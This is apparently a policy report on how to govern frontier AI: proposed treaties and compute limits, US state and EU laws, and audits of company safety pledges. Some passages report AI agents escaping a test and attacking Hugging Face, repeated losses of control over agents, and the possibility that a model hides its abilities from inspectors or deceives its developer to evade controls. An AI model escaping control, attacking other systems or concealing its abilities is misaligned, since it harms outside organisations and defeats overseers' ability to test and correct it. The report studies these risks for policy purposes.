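| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation; above 10²⁴, only a multinational consortium may develop models |
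| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, nobody may |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Regulation |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Further development depends on safety evaluations |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law treats the model as a "systemic risk" |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the government |

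The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, partly because the thresholds serve different purposes. A reporting rule only has to cover the leading models, so its threshold can be high. A ban has to stop developers before they build a dangerous model, and because nobody knows how much compute that would take, a cautious drafter sets the threshold low to leave a wide margin. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so most of the proposed treaties would have covered it.

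MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require developers that cross a compute threshold to undergo audits of the model, the company's information security and its management. Developers that passed could continue.

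These designs differ because their drafters disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should have to show that a model is safe, which would stop the doubtful cases that go ahead if inspectors must show that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying in 2024 that tests could not certify a system as safe. For instance, a model that can answer hard questions about biology may or may not be able to help an amateur build a weapon. As long as no test can establish safety, a strict requirement to prove it amounts to a halt. People who trust the tests more will find the conditional treaty sufficient, while others will be drawn towards MIRI's ban.

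### Inspectors and penalties

Under the conditional treaty, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause projects whose risks it found unacceptable. These institutes are government bodies that test models, and by early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had each set up one or something similar. The proposal has the advantage of using existing organisations. But a safety institute belongs to a government, and would need that government's support if it ordered the country's leading company to stop.

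MIRI's draft depends on a coalition led by the United States and China. Coalition members would track AI chips and check what they were being used for. Finke assumes a wider membership of China and the NATO countries, with some less capable states outside.

Under most proposals, a violation would lead to sanctions or a complaint to the Security Council, as in other treaties. Some researchers, including Scher, have suggested a stronger measure, in which members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member could stop development by withholding its key. Finke does not assume that anyone will have built such a system. Without it, he concedes, the great powers would have few material reasons to comply, and the main consequence of cheating would be damage to their reputation.

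That is a serious concession, because companies also keep pledges largely to protect their reputations. A treaty gives other governments a recognised right to complain and retaliate, and a state with many agreements to protect may value its reputation more than a company racing its competitors does. But a treaty would be much harder to abandon than a pledge only if its members attached substantial penalties, such as loss of trade or access to chips, and were prepared to impose them.

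### Ending the limits and leaving the treaty

A limit on AI also holds back new medicines and economic growth, so governments will want to know when it ends. Under MIRI's draft, the halt would last until people could develop AI without the risks that prompted it. According to Finke, the draft's conditions for ending the halt include a consensus that there are working methods for controlling superintelligent AI, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously.

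Finke instead recommends restrictions that would apply from the start and run for a fixed term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The member states would then decide whether to accept the conditions. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

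MIRI's draft continues the halt until the world has shown that it is ready to resume development. Finke's treaty expires unless its members agree to keep it, so a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to stay in the treaty, reject every proposal to extend it and wait. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed limit to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a burst of activity. He accepts this weakness because he thinks governments will refuse to join, or will cheat, if they see no way out.

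Safety-based conditions for lifting a treaty's limits also have problems. Finke describes an exercise in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make AI systems produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted its limits after the first result would have lifted them too early. Another possible condition is a long period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits in place could cause incidents on purpose.

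Ending the limits is a collective decision, but Finke recommends letting a single member withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events require it. He has in mind a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the limits while the outsider caught up. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

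The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a set of recommendations, so negotiators would still have to write its exit clause. If they left it out, the Vienna Convention would let a member withdraw if all the other parties consented, if the parties had evidently meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implied a right to it. A government that wanted to leave would probably argue that one of these conditions was met, and its rivals would disagree, at a time when a long legal dispute would be dangerous.

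### Would a world body have too much power?

People who dislike Trump may share the worry behind his phrase "globalist scheme". Inspectors who could enter every large data centre would learn the secrets of some of the world's most valuable companies. Officials who could halt training might do so to help a favoured country. If the treaty also created a single laboratory with the exclusive right to build the most advanced models, as Bilge and others have proposed, whoever controlled it might have more power than any government.

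The designers' main answer is to divide the powers. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on a network of national institutes, so no single agency would do all the auditing. In Finke's scheme, the new organisation would only propose terms, and the member states would decide. He also favours this arrangement because an organisation acting alone might choose terms that were much too strict or much too lax.

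These answers work fairly well for an inspectorate, which can report a violation without having the power to build AI itself, but they are less convincing for a joint laboratory. Finke thinks a single project could make AI development more democratic and would free its members from racing one another. But he concedes that it could become powerful compared with any single member and that most states would hesitate to create one. MIRI's draft makes a global project one of the conditions for ending the halt, so a country whose participation was essential could prolong the halt by staying out. A treaty could limit training without a joint laboratory, and the September declaration doesn't mention one.

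### Keeping the limits up to date

A compute limit goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After five years, a training run at the original limit would produce a model that would once have required 32 times as much compute. To hold ability steady, the treaty's members would have to halve the limit every year. Finke accepts that a fixed limit would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. But he is mainly concerned with when to raise the limit, and in this example a limit left unchanged for five years would already be much looser in practice.

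Most treaty designers reply that the compute threshold should not be fixed. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. The definition will need revising too, because experts disagree about whether to count only the compute used to train a model initially or also the compute used later to improve and run it. Counting only initial training would give developers an incentive to shift compute to the later stages.

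Finke also considers limits on what a model can do, such as copying itself without human help or carrying out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such limits would not loosen as algorithms improved. However, they would again depend on unreliable tests, and a developer might train a model to hide an ability from inspectors.

Frequent revision makes it harder to avoid giving power to a world body. Twenty or more governments will seldom agree on a new limit every two months, so the limit would probably have to sit in an annex that an expert body could amend. The members could restrict the experts' authority, for example by letting them lower the limit at once but requiring a vote of governments to raise it. Developers would correctly object that a handful of officials could then tighten the rules on them overnight.

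## The case for national law first and smaller steps between states

People who favour starting with national law want legislatures to turn the companies' promises into law now, while states begin with agreements that are easy to make. Congress can regulate OpenAI without asking China, so national law avoids the delay David Sacks objected to when he called the White House accord "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen", in a post quoted by Sanger (2026). Two governments that can't agree on a treaty may still agree to warn each other about an accident.

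### From pledge to law

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, says the people who drafted it knew at the time that voluntary promises would not be enough. He told Sanger that this was why President Biden followed it with an executive order. Buchanan, who has consulted for Anthropic and other companies, thinks the case for federal action is even clearer now. Biden's order created an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to write standards and test models before release. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and Sanger writes that the institute, under a new name, has been a "bit player" in the debates of 2026. An executive order can therefore be undone almost as easily as a pledge, while a law passed by Congress lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

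Wildeford pointed out in early 2025, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that pledges in other industries commonly become law. Airlines developed safety practices through their own associations, and regulators later built on those practices. A practice can also gain legal weight without a new law. If most developers hire outside auditors, a court can ask why a developer accused of negligence did not. Wildeford worries most that AI may not have the decades that aviation had to learn from its crashes.

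### A four-part test for the accord

Two days after the signing, Connor Martin assessed the accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He applied the standard he knew from his time as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), where he negotiated binding promises from companies. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American businesses for threats to national security. It can let a risky deal go ahead on conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

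The accord does best on effectiveness. Martin finds promising ideas in it, and outside auditors and board committees would probably reduce the risk if companies took them seriously. It does worse on verification. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Martin says a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. Monitoring depends on an auditor whom the company picks and pays, and the accord sets no penalty for violations.

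CFIUS gets firmer promises because a company that refuses its conditions may lose the deal. The executives at Trump's lunch did not need permission to train their next models, so he had much less to bargain with.

Martin also doubts that the accord changes the companies' incentives. Slowing down means moving money, staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer, and he thinks a company has a business reason to do that only when extra spending on safety earns at least as much as extra spending on capability. A law could create that reason by making safety failures expensive, but only if the penalties were large enough to matter to these companies.

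### What Amodei and Altman have asked for

The heads of two frontier developers have asked for regulation. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

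He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company should give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
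3. The United States and other democracies should try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought the most effective way to slow down would be to regulate all American frontier companies, Nautilus reported. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wrote that "passing laws can take time", so companies should set standards together in the meantime. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

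Anthropic would gain something from such a law, because rivals could no longer save money by skipping precautions that it already takes. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of labs in one country would be setting the rules for everyone (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). His objection applies mainly to standards that the companies agree among themselves, because a legislature would at least have to hear from Cohere and the public.

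Sam Altman called the accord "a good start" and "much better than nothing", but said more would be needed over time (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He conceded that in some sense it "has no real power", though he expected social pressure to give it some force among the companies. He has also said he would welcome a federal framework. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law on frontier models (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier it had warned the state's lawmakers that they might do to AI what an environmental law had done to housing (Albergotti, 2025, *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*).

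### Laws already in force

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

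| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; register with the state; report on new models | Document models; for the most advanced, also test them, reduce serious risks and secure them |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | "Without undue delay" |
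| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Large developers must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Internal use matters because a model can do damage before the public uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

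New York's law comes closest to turning a pledge into an obligation. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a company may weaken its framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A new state office will oversee the developers, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so at least one state will legally require the outside auditing that six companies promised Trump.

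These state laws do much better than the accord on three parts of Martin's test. Officials can see whether a company has filed its documents, an office exists to read them, and a court can impose a fine. The laws are weaker on effectiveness, because companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain. An analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that California's bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", Albergotti reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules, makes a similar complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its own policy, and fears that less willing companies will treat such documents as a formality.

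The fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to its leaked prospectus, which Martin cites. California's maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.02% of that revenue, while 3% of it would be $138 million.

The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Mowshowitz's *The Week in AI Governance* reports that in 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and Meta refused. Meta is still bound by the Act, whereas a company that declines to sign the White House accord, as Microsoft did, has no duties under that accord.

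### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

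Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on law far older than SB 53. SB 53 would have been harder to apply, because the incidents it requires companies to report mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The attack might have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI's own August proposal would help to cover such attacks by requiring developers to monitor models for attempts to break into other organisations' systems.

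The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, that would come to about $200,000 per defendant. Bonta has also asked for court orders against OpenAI, and these could cost the company far more if they changed how it tests its models. The case shows that a state can act on a frontier AI accident without waiting for Congress, but the suit came four months after the agents got out.

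### Congress after the midterms

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill to let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Many of the proposals will probably fail, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), which describes these plans.

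Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A strict law that Trump opposed would therefore need the same two-thirds of the Senate as a treaty, plus two-thirds of the House. As long as he objects, national law isn't clearly the easier route in Washington. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto because he thinks it will push Congress towards lighter rules.

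A weak federal law could leave the public with less protection if it overrode state laws. In June Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One national rulebook would be simpler for developers than different deadlines in California and New York. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one the company was proposing. The midterms have made an override much less likely, since Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

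### Rules for avoiding accidents between rivals

States can also begin with confidence-building measures, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement shows how these can work. During the 1960s, Soviet and American warships often followed each other at close range. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. A captain who saw a rival ship turn towards his own, or point its guns at him, had little time to decide whether an attack was coming.

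The two governments agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, without either having to give up any ships. Crews were not to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They were to use agreed signals to show their intentions. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

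Dangerous encounters became less common, and the navies kept talking when relations worsened in the early 1980s. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The rules could prevent misunderstandings but not deliberate collisions. Although it needed no Senate vote, the agreement was also legally binding, which made it firmer than most of the steps governments are now considering for AI.

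Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies the idea to the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September. The channel's possible value is that it makes each side less opaque to the other, so an accident is less likely to escalate. She stresses that it is not arms control. It has no verification or enforcement, and it would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power.

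If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack. A quick message from Washington that identified the agents and offered help in stopping them might prevent retaliation. It might also fail, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. A channel for such messages would be more useful if both sides had already used it for small incidents and found each other's reports accurate.

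A hotline would also depend on national law, because the US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't reported. The attack on Hugging Face ended in less time than New York gives developers to report an incident, so governments that want a working hotline will need faster reporting at home.

### Soft law and hard law

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) why states often prefer weaker agreements. They describe an agreement by how binding it is (obligation), how exact its terms are (precision) and how much power it gives an outside body to interpret and apply it (delegation). Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. States can therefore choose a different level of each, for example by agreeing on a very exact rule that isn't legally binding.

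Hard law makes promises more credible and gives states a way to settle disputes, but it is difficult to make. Lawyers argue over the wording, legislatures have to approve the text, and governments give up some of their freedom to act. Hard law is also riskier when nobody knows how a technology will develop, because a state may bind itself to something it will regret. Soft law lets states try out a rule, learn from it and make it binding later. This is a strong argument for starting with soft law on frontier AI, because experts can't yet agree on how to test a model for safety.

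Europe's agreements on military exercises followed roughly this path. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political commitment, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the figure to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and allowed inspections on one another's territory. In 1990 many of them signed a binding treaty that limited tanks and other heavy weapons. But the whole process took 15 years, and Mikhail Gorbachev's changes to Soviet policy probably did more to bring about the last two steps than the habit of giving notice did.

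Non-binding agreements can also be slow to reach. Sanger notes that Biden's officials took about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Amodei would have states start with the agreements he thinks are easiest. Governments would first ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Huamani and Chan reported that they might then agree to test models before release, later limit how fast AI can improve itself and, hardest of all, slow or pause development as a whole. Governments would give up little by banning help with biological weapons, since few of them want strangers to have such weapons. They would give up far more in a pause, which would also be much harder to verify, so success with the first agreement would be little guide to whether the last could succeed.

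Governments can make a later treaty easier by preparing at home. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop technology for verifying AI agreements between countries that don't trust each other, even though they aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. The tools would then already exist if the United States later wanted a treaty.

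### Borders, competition and political pressure

American decisions can have effects far beyond the country's borders even though, as critics of the national route point out, its laws stop there. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. An American law on training and testing would also protect people in Kenya and Norway, although they would have no vote on it. The law would do little about a model that a Chinese company trained in China and released for anyone to download.

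Sacks thinks national rules would slow only the countries that adopt them. Fortune (2026) reported that he told Amodei in August that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". This warning doesn't fit the laws in California and New York well, because they make companies publish documents and report accidents but don't require approval before a model is released. It applies better to Cantwell's pre-release audits, which could delay a model for weeks. China has also required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023, although officials look largely for banned political content. How much audits would reduce America's lead would depend on how long they took and what companies could do in the meantime, and Congress could set both in the law.

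Small steps may also reduce the pressure for larger ones. In mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for a slower pace of AI development. Two weeks later the leaders of Anthropic and xAI, along with Sam Altman's deputy at OpenAI, signed an accord. The AI critic Gary Marcus noted in Nautilus that it did not mention slowing down. A president who can point to a signing ceremony, or to a new hotline with Beijing, has less reason to ask Congress or China for anything more demanding.

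So far the pressure has continued. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the accord and that Democrats were still preparing new rules in December. But OpenAI's accidents were in the news throughout those weeks, so a quiet year would be a better test of whether the accord and the hotline had made politicians complacent.

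## Whether AI companies have kept their pledges

The White House accord is too new to show whether AI companies keep voluntary pledges, but the promises they made in 2023 and 2024 are old enough to check. They are also a fair comparison because the signatories overlap. Of the accord's signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia made both earlier pledges, and xAI made the 2024 one.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

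The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Each company made the same eight commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
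3. Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what models can and can't do.
7. Do research on the risks to society.
8. Use AI to help with society's greatest problems.

The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The promises also outlasted Biden's executive order.

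Two years after the first signing, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first thorough audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each worded from the pledge itself. The questions included whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model, and whether it took steps to protect children.

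The researchers then collected what each company had published by the end of 2024, including blog posts, research papers, technical reports and product policies. They used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, and they agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

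The average score was 53%. No company earned every point. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30, and Apple came last with four.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
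| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages only work if Adobe scored 50%.)

The July 2023 group scored much higher than the September group. The first group's two-month head start explains little of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation, because it was the only one of the first seven companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at large developers, and it scored no better than the weakest companies in the September group. The forum's six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The kind of company therefore seems to matter more than the date it signed. This is mildly encouraging for the accord, because the five companies that signed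 both it and the 2023 pledge averaged 71%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic showed that it had an insider-threat programme. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a theft could undo much of the company's work on its other pledges.

Companies scored an average of 34% on rewarding people who report flaws, and eight scored zero. That result is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme attracts few reports if nobody outside the company knows about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

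Companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%, but many received those points only because they made no such models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

OpenAI had the audit's highest score, 83%, but one of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. The audit had therefore found a weakness at OpenAI much like the one behind the ignored warnings of 2026.

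### What the audit could not see

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment to publish reports on models, nothing in the 2023 pledge required companies to publish evidence that they were keeping it. Apple, for example, may have tested its models thoroughly without disclosing it. Companies also have good reason to withhold some information about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account of their security would help a thief. The average score of 53% is therefore closer to the share of promises that an outsider could confirm than to the share that companies kept.

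The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undercut them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Yes-or-no scoring can also miss important gaps in a company's policies. OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, but in 2026 it told researchers at the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

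The audit's largest gap is that it can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed and what it would have done if it hadn't signed.

A year after the first signing, journalists at MIT Technology Review wrote to the original seven companies about their pledges, and all but Inflection replied. The replies showed progress on red-teaming, marking AI-made content and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. These findings largely agree with the audit's, which is some reassurance that the audit's results did not depend on an odd choice of questions.

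### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The pledge companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it required a document by a set date. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

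The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk down, which is a stronger promise than anything in the White House accord.

Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was still a draft (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The number was still twelve in December 2025 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026), so companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

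All six companies that later signed the accord were among the twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, so their total is eight of twenty.

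More recent evidence covers only some of these companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as still having no published framework, 16 months after the deadline. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but seven outside experts assign the grades, and anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

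Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, and none had published a safety framework by December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, but they were among 17 Chinese companies that made similar promises in December 2024 to an industry alliance backed by the Chinese state. The 17 companies said they would assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards.

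Outsiders can confirm little of this. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks but has not released the results.

Mistral, the leading European developer, has the same record that could reasonably lead an American official to conclude that Chinese companies' international pledges are worth little. It also received the lowest score of all nine companies in the institute's index. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Mistral and xAI did not. Because China already requires security assessments, its developers may see less need to publish their own policies. The reviewers thought Z.ai's grade owed more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own leadership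 on safety.

### Frameworks that are too vague to break

At Seoul, companies promised to follow their safety frameworks as well as publish them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and found that the wording was often too vague to show whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would score 51%, almost three times the median. Companies could therefore raise many of their low scores by adopting measures already in another company's framework.

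In the Seoul text, the companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that met the deadline with an unclear threshold has therefore not fully kept its promise.

In 2026, two years after the Seoul summit, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks fully into practice. The institute recorded the work as still in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It could not independently verify what the companies told it.

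### Promises that companies changed or delayed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with help from METR. The policy committed the company to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing the collective action problem facing any developer that pauses alone.

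That is a serious reason, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong rivals. Rapid progress had probably made the promise harder to keep. METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger could rise gradually without clear thresholds and there would be no single moment when anyone had to act.

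Anthropic did keep a less demanding part of the same policy. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's danger thresholds, so it strengthened the security around the model's weights and made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and determine that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, in that strict limits at OpenAI may do less to protect the public once a rival has released a dangerous model.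 The clause doesn't lower any safeguard by itself, but it makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Four of the accord's six signatories had therefore retreated from the most demanding part of their earlier promises before signing it.

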